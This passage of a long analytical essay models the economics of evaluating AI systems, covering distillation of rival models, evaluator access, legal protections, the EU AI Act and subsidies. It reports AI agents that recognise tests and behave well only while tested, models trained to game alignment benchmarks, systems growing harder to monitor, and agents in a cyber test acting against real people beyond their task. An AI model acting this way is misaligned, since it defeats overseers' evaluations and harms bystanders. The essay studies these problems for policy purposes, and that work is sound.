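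| 8 per simulation if the full cost is at most 20 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 23.3 |
| Payment to Bobble for cuts below 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 20 | 30.0 |

Both conditional policies require the government to measure what an evaluation really costs. Otherwise Bobble could claim cuts it hasn't made, or make the sandbox easy to use while the assistant becomes harder to understand.

An unconditional subsidy works as intended if it is too large for the developer to offset. In this example, once the subsidy exceeds 10, Bobble has no spending left to cut, so every further unit lowers Alice's cost. Bobble could cancel the extra subsidy only by paying to make its own system harder to evaluate, which would gain it nothing.

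A developer that fears evaluation does have a reason to pay for obfuscation. In unfair guessing, suppose simulation costs 2, which is too much for the evaluator, and the government offers a subsidy of 0.5. The cost to the evaluator would fall to 1.5, below the threshold of 1.8, so the developer spends 0.15 to raise the full cost to just over 2.3. The evaluator still doesn't simulate and the government never pays the subsidy, so the offer's only effect is the extra obfuscation. The developer would gain up to 1.8 by preventing simulation, so it would give up only if the subsidy exceeded 3.8, almost twice the original cost of a simulation.

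## When a high cost protects against copying

Source code, documentation and unlimited trial runs help customers work out what a system will do, but they also help competitors build one that does the same thing. A developer may therefore want to keep evaluation difficult even if it has nothing to hide from its customers.

### Predicting a system and reproducing it

Anyone who could predict a system's output for every possible input with little effort would no longer need the system, because they could use the predictions instead. Predicting a system completely is therefore a form of copying it. Most evaluators need to predict much less. Alice only needs to know whether the assistant will steal her money, whereas a copier needs good outputs across all the tasks that customers pay for.

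How closely the costs of evaluation and copying move together depends on the kind of access. If a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy at once, but an evaluator still has to test it. By contrast, a customer learns a lot from a formal proof that a program never reveals a password, while a competitor learns almost nothing. Ordinary questions and answers lie in between, because each answer gives an evaluator some evidence and gives a copier an example for *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs.

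A copy made by distillation can be a poor guide to the original. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting models against distillation, cites research in which distilled models often lost the safety training of the models they imitated. Someone who tested such a copy might learn how good the original is at mathematics, but not which dangerous requests it refuses. Copying can therefore become cheap without lowering the cost of the evaluation Alice needs.

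### A product that a rival may copy

Suppose a product earns its developer 100 if nobody else sells it. If a rival sells a copy, the two compete and each earns 40. Consumers gain 50 with one seller and 120 with two. The rival copies the product if copying costs less than 40. The table shows payoffs after all costs.

| Development cost | Copying | Developer | Rival | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
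| 60 | prevented | 40 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 60 | possible at a cost of 39 | 0 (builds nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | prevented | 70 | 0 | 50 | 120 |
| 30 | possible at a cost of 39 | 10 | 1 | 120 | 131 |

If development costs 60, the developer expects to lose 20 once the rival arrives, so it doesn't build the product and everyone gets zero. If development costs 30, the developer still builds it. Competition then gains consumers 70, the two sellers together take in 20 less than one seller would, and the rival spends 39, so total welfare rises by 11. With these figures, copying raises total welfare whenever the developer can still recover its development cost, and reduces it to zero otherwise.

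The developer has a harder choice when customers also need to evaluate the product. Suppose that development costs 60 and that, as in the trust game, customers buy only if evaluation costs them less than 20. The rival copies the system if copying costs less than 40. If copying costs three times as much as evaluation, the developer can choose a level of access at which evaluation costs 15 and copying costs 45. Customers then buy and the rival stays out. If copying costs only as much as evaluation, no level of access both attracts customers and keeps the rival out. The developer needs copying to cost more than twice as much as evaluation, and a protective measure that doubles both costs doesn't change this ratio.

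### How costly imitation protects innovators

Manufacturers have long sold products that competitors can buy and take apart. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing it and took about 70 per cent as long. Competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

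At the average ratio, a product that costs 60 to develop costs 39 to copy, which would stop the developer in the example from building it. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, explain why firms still innovate. A competitor has to notice the product, analyse it, set up production and bring its version to market, and until then the innovator is the only seller. Samuelson and Scotchmer conclude that a right to reverse-engineer manufactured goods weakens the incentive to innovate but generally leaves it strong enough, while lowering prices and helping other firms make improvements.

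The two firms can also avoid the expense of reverse engineering by agreeing on a licence. In the example, the rival would pay almost 39 for the licence instead of spending 39 on copying. The developer would then take in almost 79 and build the product, and the total would be 140, compared with 90 when nobody can copy. Any copying cost above 20 would be enough, because the fee only has to fill the developer's gap between 40 and 60. A moderate copying cost can therefore be better overall than a prohibitive one. This calculation assumes a single rival. When more firms could enter, Samuelson and Scotchmer expect the innovator to let its licensees compete until further copying is no longer profitable, which leaves the innovator with less.

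These protections fail when copying becomes very fast and cheap. By 1983, developing a new computer chip cost $40 million to $50 million, but a competitor could clone one in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000, at most 0.25% of the original cost. The US Congress responded with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. The Act lets a competitor copy a chip's layout to study it and use the lessons in a new chip, provided the new chip's design is original. Samuelson and Scotchmer consider this rule economically sound because it lets competitors learn from existing chips but still makes them spend time and money. They also cite commentators who thought the industry had greatly overstated the problem of chip piracy.

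Samuelson and Scotchmer are more suspicious of a Florida law against *plug-molding*, in which a competitor uses a finished boat hull to make a mould for identical hulls. Some restriction may have been justified, since the technique made imitation very cheap. But the law covered designs that already existed, required no originality and had no time limit. Protection for old designs can't encourage anyone to create them, so they suspect that the boat builders had lobbied for an advantage. They would support a law that protected only new and somewhat creative designs, for long enough to let the builder recover its investment.

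Gallini (1992), in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation*, shows that a longer patent gives rivals more reason to invent around it, so extending it may not increase the incentive to do research. Suppose the rival in the example can invent around a patent at a cost of 30. If the patent lasts for three quarters of the product's life or less, the rival does at least as well by waiting for it to expire. If the patent lasts longer, the rival enters immediately, and the developer's revenue falls from 85 to 40. A patent for only one third of the product's life brings in 60, which just covers development, and the total is about 123 because consumers benefit from competition for the remaining two thirds. Gallini concludes that the best patents are short enough to discourage imitation.

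Patents also let others evaluate an invention but not copy it, since the inventor has to publish how it works in return for the exclusive right to sell it. Secrecy protects the inventor only by keeping others from learning how the invention works, and it has no expiry date. Samuelson and Scotchmer consider it socially wasteful to spend money making a product hard to analyse, although they acknowledge that firms would have less reason to do so if the law banned reverse engineering.

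### What developers allege about distillation

Language models resemble chips more than machine tools, because customers receive the valuable part of the product, its answers, in a form that a competitor can reuse. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that laboratories routinely apply it to their own models. It objects to rivals using it covertly to acquire abilities for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them.

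Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three laboratories combined. It also said that OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025 and that Google published its own account in 2026.

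Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar allegations against six companies in a joint advisory and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

These documents are good evidence that Anthropic detected heavy use that broke its rules, but weaker evidence of what the copiers gained. The number of exchanges measures effort, and a laboratory may discard much of what it collects or use it to grade its own models. Anthropic says that its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures. The three agencies infer the importance of distillation mainly from the scale and sophistication of the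 campaigns. Their chronology also wrongly includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, since these models came out in August and September 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

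Applying the worked example to distillation instead requires knowing how much revenue the developer loses to the copies and whether the rest still pays for development. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies provide this information, so nobody can tell whether distillation is more like the case in which the product disappears or the case in which consumers gain.

Anthropic also makes an argument that does not depend on its revenue, which is that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using a model to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites research on lost safety training that supports part of this claim. In the example, copying a product with a development cost of 30 raises the total by 11, so the copy would do more harm than good if it caused more than 11 units of damage to outsiders. This argument applies to dangerous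 abilities, so it does not justify equal protection for a model's skill at writing advertisements.

### What the protections do to copiers and users

Anthropic says in general terms that it looks for patterns of use that suggest distillation, blocks suspicious requests and bans the accounts involved. It shows a summary of the model's internal reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and it can require users to prove their identity. Developers also rely on restrictive terms, such as OpenAI's, which prohibit distilling its models.

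In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested several protections that alter the provider's answers. A small open model answered 10,000 questions in mathematics, coding and general conversation. Jiang trained a smaller model on the answers, then repeated the training with nine versions of the protections. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each protection, except the length limit, for which it shows the milder of two versions. The last column gives the scores that ordinary users would get from the protected model.

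| Protection | Copy's score in mathematics | Copy's score in coding | Protected model's own score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | about 72% |
| Deliberate errors in 30% of answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | about 60% |
| Working removed, only the answer shown | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |
| Answers limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) | 67.4% | 89.0% | about 75% |

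Removing the worked steps from outputs was the only defense that made the copied model much worse, and it did so only in mathematics. Adding deliberate errors hurt users far more than it hurt the copier. Jiang concludes that any output useful to legitimate users is also useful for distillation.

Deleting the steps from a correct solution should leave a correct answer, so the fall from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent when the working was removed suggests that the procedure often lost or garbled the answer as well. If so, the experiment exaggerates the harm to users who only want the answer, and perhaps also the protection. The smaller model was already competent before it received any of these answers, so its steady coding scores may partly reflect that earlier ability. Jiang also tested only one pair of related models and a copier who did not try to adapt. A commercial developer that hides a model's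 private reasoning but still gives a full explanation may therefore harm its users much less than the experiment suggests.

There is little evidence from real use. Anthropic says that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training, but does not report by how much. It also describes how Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from one Claude model after safeguards hindered the attempt. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they considered less well guarded. The safeguards protected the first model but moved at least some of the copying to others. A developer that counts only the attempts on its best-protected model will overestimate how much copying it has prevented.

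### How protection affects evaluation

When a developer hides a model's reasoning, an evaluator loses information even if the answers stay the same. *Hiding in Plain Sight* notes that visible reasoning offers practical insight into how a model reaches its answers and strengthens trust in them. If the developer provides a summary instead, the evaluator has to trust that it leaves out nothing important. Altered reasoning is worse, because the evaluator may draw conclusions from steps that the model never took. The paper develops alterations that make a copy worse and are hard to detect. If a copier can't detect them, an outside evaluator probably can't either.

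Similarly, the US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. But a large test of a model can look much like distillation. Anthropic describes the typical signs of distillation as a massive volume of highly repetitive requests in a few areas. Someone who measures how often a model writes insecure code may send thousands of similar requests about code. If the provider secretly alters the answers, the tester will evaluate a system that ordinary customers never use. Blocking the tester would do less damage, because the tester would know that the evaluation had failed.

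Copying can also make evaluation unreliable. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anyone who evaluated Kimi as a customer during those days might have been testing Claude. Protection against this practice would make it more likely that evaluators are testing the model they think they are.

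Independent researchers object more to how broadly the rules apply than to the aim of stopping copiers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' terms and account bans discourage good-faith safety research, and asked developers to promise not to punish it. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Many independent evaluators and new competitors would use the same kinds of account. A check that takes an honest researcher an hour adds little to the evaluation cost, but a refusal without appeal makes it prohibitive. Anthropic has not said how many legitimate applicants it turns away.

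American copyright law offers a precedent for this concern. In 1998, Congress banned most attempts to get around the technical locks on digital films and music. The ban had exceptions for encryption research, but Samuelson and Scotchmer found that researchers still took a legal risk if they published their results. In one case, opponents invoked the law against a scientific paper about flaws in digital watermarks. The rules also gave copyright owners a way to keep competing products off the market. Samuelson and Scotchmer would have preferred a general right to reverse-engineer, except when done to enable infringement.

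Advocates of open models, whose developers publish the weights, emphasise competition as well as scrutiny. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), count greater competition, innovation and transparency among the benefits. In the worked example, consumers gain 70 when a second seller arrives, so the advocates have a strong case wherever developers can recover their costs without being the only seller. Their case is weaker for a model that costs so much to develop that nobody would fund it without a period of exclusive sales. A successful open model also doesn't show that cheap copying is harmless if its developer built it partly from the outputs of a closed one.

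The Chip Act suggests a compromise by letting competitors study a chip but not sell a clone. A developer's terms could likewise allow anyone to test a model and publish the findings, but forbid them to train a competing model on its outputs. Such terms would keep honest evaluation cheap, but would not stop a copier who lies about their purpose. Samuelson and Scotchmer warn that rules based on purpose lead to expensive disputes about intent. Enforcement is even harder when a copier never deals with the developer. Martindale notes that developers may find it easy to stop direct extraction but much harder to stop laboratories that buy other people's conversations.

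### Evidence about a developer's motives

A developer that fears copying and one that fears embarrassment may both hide a model's reasoning and restrict access to it. To distinguish them, an analyst can check whether the developer releases information that would help an evaluator but not a copier. Counts of serious failures in internal tests and of researchers blocked by mistake give a rival almost nothing to train a model on, so a developer worried only about copying has little reason to withhold them. The risk of copying can't explain a refusal to release them, but the refusal doesn't prove that the developer fears embarrassment, since it may fear lawsuits or bad publicity that it considers unfair.

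A second test is whether the developer would accept safer forms of access. For example, it could let approved auditors run tests on its own premises, where they would see the hidden reasoning but could not take it away. If it rejects every such arrangement, including those that would give a copier nothing, it probably has another reason for secrecy. Its terms of use may also indicate its motive, since a concern about copying would explain a ban on training rival models but not a ban on publishing test results, which restricts scrutiny.

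The analyst should also compare how long the barrier lasts with how long the model is worth copying. Florida's permanent protection for old boat designs could not plausibly have encouraged new ones. Hiding a model's reasoning is similarly hard to justify years after better models have become freely available, unless the old reasoning would expose methods that the developer still uses or help someone do serious harm.

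Effects matter more to a customer than motives, and researchers could measure them directly. They could extend Jiang's experiment by asking outside evaluators to predict how the protected model will behave in new situations, with and without each protection. A good protection would make the copies much worse and the evaluators' predictions only slightly worse. Heavy paraphrasing already fails to make the copies much worse. For commercial models, researchers could count copying attempts against all developers and faults discovered by outsiders, before and after a developer introduces a restriction. Outsiders might find fewer faults because the model had improved. But if the developer's own tests still found as many faults as before, the restriction would be reducing scrutiny.

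## Estimating and setting evaluation costs for AI systems

Alice pays a single bill of $7,000 and gets a certain answer. Someone who wants to rely on a real AI system faces several bills, and the answer may be wrong. To compare such a case with the thresholds in the models, an analyst can add up the bills and divide by how informative the result is:

$$c = \frac{\text{computing} + \text{expert time} + \text{access} + \text{legal risk} + \text{delay}}{\text{informativeness}}$$

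Informativeness here means the value of the actual result to the evaluator, divided by the value of an exact forecast to the same evaluator. A test is worth buying if its total cost is less than the value of its result. Dividing both amounts by the informativeness gives the familiar rule of buying if *c*, the total cost divided by the informativeness, is less than the value of an exact forecast.

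In the trust game with payoffs of 25, dividing the bill by the test's informativeness gives exact answers for one important kind of error. Suppose a dishonest assistant recognises Alice's test with probability *t* and then behaves well, while an honest one always passes. The test catches only a share 1 − *t* of the dishonest assistants, so its informativeness is 1 − *t*. Bobble still defects at a rate of *c*/100, and the deal still collapses when *c* exceeds 20, but *c* is now the bill divided by 1 − *t*.

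| Chance of recognising the test | Effective cost of a $7,000 test | Alice tests | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7,000 | 83% of the time | 7.0% of the time |
| 10% | $7,778 | 93% | 7.8% |
| 16% | $8,333 | 99% | 8.3% |
| above 16.7% | no price is low enough | never, because she walks out | whenever she would trust it |

The division doesn't work for the last row, because the test misses too many dishonest assistants to deter a developer that earns six times as much by defecting. An analyst should check that the test catches enough of them to deter defection before calculating an effective cost.

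With other kinds of error, informativeness also depends on what the evaluator already believes. For example, a test might be wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not Bobble will defect. If Alice thinks Bobble defects one time in ten, the test delivers 84 per cent of the value of an exact forecast. If she thinks it defects one time in fifty, the test delivers only 34 per cent, because most alarms are then false and lead her to turn down good deals.

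### What the bills come to

Running the tests is often the smallest part of an evaluation's cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine AI agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each and about $4,400 per model. Longer tasks and newer models can cost far more, so these figures are only a starting point for estimating the cost of evaluating a current agent.

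Expert time usually costs more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, and METR accepted free computing but no payment. At an assumed $6,000 per person per week, the 27.5 person-weeks of labour would cost $165,000. This was an unusually deep investigation of a company, so it is a poor guide to the price of testing one product. Evaluators and developers rarely publish what an external test before release costs, so an analyst needs quotes from several evaluators to estimate it.

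Giving an evaluator access to an AI system costs both the developer and the evaluator money. The developer has to prepare systems and answer questions, and the evaluator has to protect what it receives. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a substantial amount of computing credit, and in May other attackers probed its public systems. METR (2026) believes that neither group reached sensitive information, but it increased its security spending after what it called near-misses. Estimates of evaluation costs should include this spending, even though it appears in no single project's budget.

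An evaluation that goes wrong can itself cause delay. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describes how agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. An analyst can price a delay as the profit the deal would have earned in the meantime. If a deal would earn €250,000 a year, a four-week wait costs about €19,000.

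Legal risk is the hardest part of an evaluation's cost to estimate. The simplest method is to multiply the chance of a dispute by what it would cost, so a 1 per cent chance of losing €1 million adds €10,000 to the estimate. Neither number has a reliable public source for AI research. A university's lawyers may also refuse a project that looks cheap on this calculation, which makes the evaluation cost effectively infinite for that researcher.

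### Which parts fall by themselves

Computing costs are falling fastest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The rate starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Estimates also vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

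An evaluator can't get the full 13-fold saving, because it comes from replacing a model with a cheaper one that scores as well, and an evaluator can't replace the model it has to test. If Alice wants to know whether this year's assistant will rob her, she has to run that assistant at this year's price. She can save only on the AI models that help her test it, for example by inventing test cases or reading the records of each run.

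Evaluation also takes less expert time when machines can do the experts' work, and formal verification is the clearest example. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Earlier projects took experts years, and verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports the length of Claude's proofs, which nobody has to read because a computer checks every step.

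These proofs concern ordinary software, and nobody can yet prove in the same way that a language model will be honest, but they can still help Alice. If the program that carries out payments provably sends money only to accounts she has approved, a dishonest assistant can't steal her savings, and she has much less reason to predict what it will do. Cheap verification then changes the base game by removing the worst outcome. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part becomes stating the right property and modelling the system correctly. Their firm sells this kind of expertise, but the argument is sound. For example, a proof that money goes only to approved accounts doesn't protect Alice if the assistant can approve accounts.

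Evaluations are becoming less informative. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If the chance that a system recognises a test rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the test becomes useless to Alice even if it also becomes thirteen times cheaper.

| Part of the cost | What happens if the developer does nothing | What the developer can change |
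|---|---|---|
| Computing | AI helpers get much cheaper, but a new model still has to run at its own price | prices, usage limits and free credits |
| Expert time | falls where AI can do the analysis | documentation and staff time for questions |
| Access | changes little | almost everything |
| Legal risk | changes when the law does | terms of use and promises not to sue |
| Delay | grows as evaluators add security measures | how early evaluators get the system |
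| Informativeness | falls as systems learn to recognise tests | training against known tests, and whether evaluators see the system's reasoning |

The last entry matters most because a developer can reduce informativeness without meaning to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark was merely trained to game it, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Any precise number in the denominator for that second question is a guess, so an analyst should calculate *c* for a wide range of values.

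### What METR saw and what everyone else could learn

When METR assessed Anthropic, the company made evaluation easy for METR but left it prohibitively difficult for others. METR's staff saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed the people involved. METR described this access as unprecedented, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

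In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed something, say whether its findings depended on the missing information, and publish its main conclusions about risk.

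METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Readers without access can check only part of this. Bot Mutiny reports that benchmark scores show a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The published evidence therefore supports some acceleration but leaves its size uncertain. Readers have to rely on METR for much of the rest, including whether anything is likely to slow progress soon, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

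METR's earlier reviews offer some reassurance that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. When it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

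Access to the private version of the August report made a difference to that second review. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two, so its readers could not tell how close the company was to its own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

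A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on December 4 that the material was too commercially sensitive to share with the committee. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Anthropic's stated reason, preventing copying, is credible for much of what it removed. Measurements of training and computing would plainly help a rival, and Anthropic didn't avoid all scrutiny, since it let METR publish a conclusion that made Anthropic's own August report look too cautious. The reason is less convincing for its refusal to show the document to a parliamentary committee, which doesn't train models. The company may fear leaks, but it could have offered to let a few members or their technical adviser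 read the document under supervision. A second independent evaluator with the same access as METR would be better still, because if the two agreed, outsiders would have evidence that doesn't rest on one organisation's judgment.

### Voluntary access and legal protection

Most deep evaluations of AI developers currently depend on the developer's consent. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also mentioned an agreement with the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent external evaluators.

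Requiring consent protects the developer from the losses in the Joint Project, because the developer can turn away anyone who might steal secrets or copy the system. But a developer that controls access will tend to allow only as much as benefits it, as Bobble did when it cut the cost to just under 20 and left Alice with almost nothing. It can also stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) asks how independent an evaluator with such close ties can be. Anthropic's answer is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it for money. That addresses bribery but not the fear of losing access, which a multi-year agreement would reduce.

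Legal protection helps researchers whom no developer has invited to evaluate its models. The strongest protection is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models. They also promise not to retaliate by legal or technical means against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's confidential data.

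American law offers researchers less protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research into harmful outputs of generative AI from the ban on getting around digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that an exemption wouldn't remove the obstacles to this research, which came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

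By that reasoning, if a promise not to sue lowers the legal part of the cost, a developer that still wants to keep researchers out can be expected to raise the access part with identity checks and usage limits. The European code handles this better because it also covers technical retaliation. The main danger is that copiers and thieves will pose as researchers, as they could under terms of use that allow testing but forbid copying.

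### Subsidies, compulsory evaluation and secure rooms

A public subsidy suits cases like the trust game, where evaluators can't afford tests that would make a good deal possible. It would fund theft in the Joint Project and a transfer in unfair guessing. A developer may also respond to a subsidy by making evaluation more expensive, which can cancel its effect, as in Bobble's case. Governments can instead fund shared public tools, because a developer can't raise the price of software that is already public. The AI Security Institute began releasing parts of its evaluation software in June 2026. The tests should stay private, though, because developers can train their models on published ones.

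Developers cannot refuse a compulsory evaluation. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to evaluate their models and try to provoke failures, though they can do this themselves. Article 92 also allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's usual interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that withholds access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

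These powers address the weakness of voluntary access, because a developer with something to hide can't decline. They also put the developer in the same position as in unfair guessing, where it has to play and loses whatever the evaluator can take. Article 78 therefore obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. The developer can still release a model later in Europe or not at all, which resembles the refusals in the Joint Project, or hand over the source code in a form that takes months to understand. The Act is unclear about models a developer uses only internally, where METR's work was most revealing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could dispute a demand for evidence about such models.

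Under secure access, auditors work on the developer's premises or equipment and take away only their conclusions. This avoids the conflict between trust and privacy that a single evaluation cost creates, and would suit both a voluntary arrangement and an evaluation under Article 92. Anthropic describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

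The weakness of secure access is that outsiders get a conclusion they can't check, and the developer has a reason to call embarrassing facts confidential. METR's right to say when a redaction mattered partly remedies this, since it tells readers when to be suspicious. A stronger rule would let a second body, such as a regulator, read the full version and decide whether each redaction protects against copying. Secure access also concentrates valuable secrets among a few auditors, and the attacks on METR suggest that this will attract thieves.

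### A regulator considers a subsidy

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The payoffs are ten times those of Alice and Bobble. If the agent behaves, the company and the developer each gain €250,000. If it diverts money, the company loses €1 million and the developer gains €1.5 million. A third-party test costs €210,000, made up of €30,000 for computing, €120,000 for twenty weeks of expert time, €30,000 for access and security, €10,000 for legal risk and €20,000 for delay. A dishonest agent recognises the test one time in ten. The regulator is considering paying €60,000 towards each test. These figures are illustrative, and the calculations assume that the parties reach the better equilibrium when one exists.

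1. *Find out what problem the test would solve.* Here the developer would gladly commit to an honest agent if the company could see that it had done so, and the company gains nothing by learning the developer's secrets. This is a trust game, so a lower cost can help both sides. If the test also revealed a customer's passwords, the regulator should stop here and redesign it.

2. *Check that the test can deter misconduct.* Diverting money again pays six times as much as honesty, so the limit on recognition is again one in six, and a rate of one in ten passes. At one in five no subsidy would make the company sign, and the regulator should spend its money on more realistic tests.

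3. *Compare the effective cost with the threshold.* The threshold is €200,000. Without a subsidy, the effective cost is €210,000/0.9, or about €233,000, so the company walks away and both sides get nothing. With the subsidy it is €167,000. The company signs, tests the agent 93 per cent of the time and gains about €42,000 on average, while the developer gains €250,000. The public pays about €56,000 per deal, which leaves a total gain of €236,000. About 17 per cent of agents are still dishonest, and one in six of those gets away with it.

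4. *Ask whether the cost will fall anyway.* Suppose that €20,000 of the computing bill goes on AI helpers, whose price falls 13-fold in a year. The effective cost then drops only to about €213,000, which is still too high. The regulator would have to wait for expert time to become cheaper too, and it has no good forecast of that.

5. *Work out how the developer will respond.* The developer can raise its access fee by up to €30,000 before the company walks away. The company's gain then falls to almost nothing and the share of dishonest agents rises to 20 per cent. The regulator should therefore pay only if the developer keeps its fee at the present level.

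6. *Price the protection against copying.* If a secure room adds €20,000 to each test, the effective cost becomes €189,000, which still leaves the deal worthwhile. The company's average gain shrinks to about €14,000, however, so any further requirement of this kind would need a larger subsidy.

7. *Compare other uses of the money.* A shared set of testing tools that halved the expert time would save as much per test as the subsidy. If it cost €2 million to build, it would be the cheaper choice once companies signed more than 36 deals.

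On these numbers, the regulator should offer the subsidy for a first group of deals, with the access fee capped, and start work on shared tools if more than a few dozen deals look likely. That decision is most likely to change if the estimates of how often agents recognise the test, or how much expert time it takes, are wrong. The regulator can measure both in the first group by comparing agents' behaviour in the test with their behaviour when handling real payments, and by requiring testers to report their hours. It should judge the subsidy by how many companies sign and how many agents turn out to be dishonest, rather than by the share of deals that include a test, which would stay at 93 per cent even if the subsidy doubled.
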